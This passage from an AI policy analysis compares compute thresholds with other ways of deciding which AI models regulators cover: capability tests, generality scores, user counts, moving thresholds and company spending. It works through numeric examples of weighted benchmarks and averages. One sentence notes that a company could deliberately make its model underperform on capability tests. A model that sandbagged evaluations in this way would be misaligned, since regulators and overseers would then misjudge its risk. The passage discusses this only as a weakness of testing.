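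Some people appear on both sides. Hooker co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 as an example, but the paper had 24 authors and Hooker did not necessarily support the number. Matteo Pistillo, who wrote the law journal article with Heim and others, also studied loopholes in compute thresholds with Pablo Villalobos. Ansari notes that their list of loopholes includes distillation, the reuse of existing models and extra computation at run time.

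The two sides also agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk, although they think Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Hooker would keep compute as one part of a broader index.

Lawyers and machine-learning researchers disagree most about when a regulator has to act. Compute is the best measure available in time if precautions must be in place during training, but tests of the model's abilities are more informative if the duties can wait until it is finished.

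### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

| Basis for the rule | Ease of measurement | When it is known | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easy, given a counting method | Estimated before training | Low |
| Capability tests | Hard, because results depend on the choice and conduct of tests | After at least some training | Moderate for benchmarks, high for expert testing |
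| Generality score | Hard, because it combines tests of several abilities | After at least some training | Moderate to high |
| Number of users | Easy for an online service, hard for downloaded weights | After release | Low for an online service |
| Company's size or spending | Fairly easy from accounts | Before training | Low |

Capability tests measure risk more directly than compute does, but Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describe similar weaknesses in these tests. Slightly rewording a question can change the result, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. A test can also miss a dangerous ability that the model has, and a company could deliberately make its model do badly.

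Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a practical version for the AI Act. A regulator would choose a varied set of benchmarks and weight them using principal component analysis, a statistical method. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reached that of a reference model. To save work, providers could stop testing a model that did poorly on individual benchmarks.

Suppose the tests cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A new model scores 80, 50, 70 and 90, and the reference model scores 75, 55, 75 and 90:

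New model: 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 71

Reference model: 0.3 × 75 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 72

The new model falls just short, but with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for the first two tests, it would win by 77 to 76. The choice of tests and weights can therefore decide a close case, just as the counting method can when the measure is compute.

Their example uses GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the reference. A regulator that kept that reference would cover more models each year, so this approach needs updating as much as the 10^25 threshold does. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend an update every six months. They also suggest private benchmarks, so that developers cannot train their models on the questions.

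A generality score instead measures whether a model is general-purpose at all. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose testing the same four areas of ability as in their study of modified models and averaging the results. The outcome depends on the type of average. For a model that scores 4, 4, 4 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 3.25, the geometric mean 2.83 and the harmonic mean 2.29. With a pass mark of 3, the model would count as general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean, because the other two penalise a single weak area more heavily. Burden and colleagues leave both the average and the pass mark to policymakers. Their method could replace the Commission's 10^23 criterion, but it would not identify the most dangerous models.

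The number of users is a good guide to how many people a faulty model could harm. Heim and Koessler point out that it is a poor guide to harm before release, such as the theft of a model's weights. It also misses models that only a few people use, but for something very dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute to catch the most widely used models.

Hooker would replace the fixed line with a moving one that selects the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. The EU already uses a moving line for the risk of poverty, which it sets at 60% of median income. But the number of models selected would depend on how many the regulator ranked. A developer also could not know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

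Hooker argues that fixed lines suit quantities with a stable statistical distribution, such as birth weight. Speed limits, which Hooker also counts as a success, suggest that a better test is whether a given value carries about the same risk over time. A speed limit works because a given speed stays about as dangerous from year to year, even if drivers' habits change. Training compute fails this test because better algorithms and run-time reasoning change what a model trained with a given amount can do.

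A law could instead regulate companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI development each year. A company would know its duties before it started a training run, and officials would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The duties could also cover run-time reasoning and models that the company uses only internally. But a large company may build nothing dangerous, while a small one may cheaply modify a powerful model released by someone else. A test based on last year's spending would also miss a start-up that has just raised enough money for its first large training run. The American state laws avoid part of this problem by applying their revenue test only to developers that have already met the compute threshold, but they therefore keep that threshold's weaknesses.
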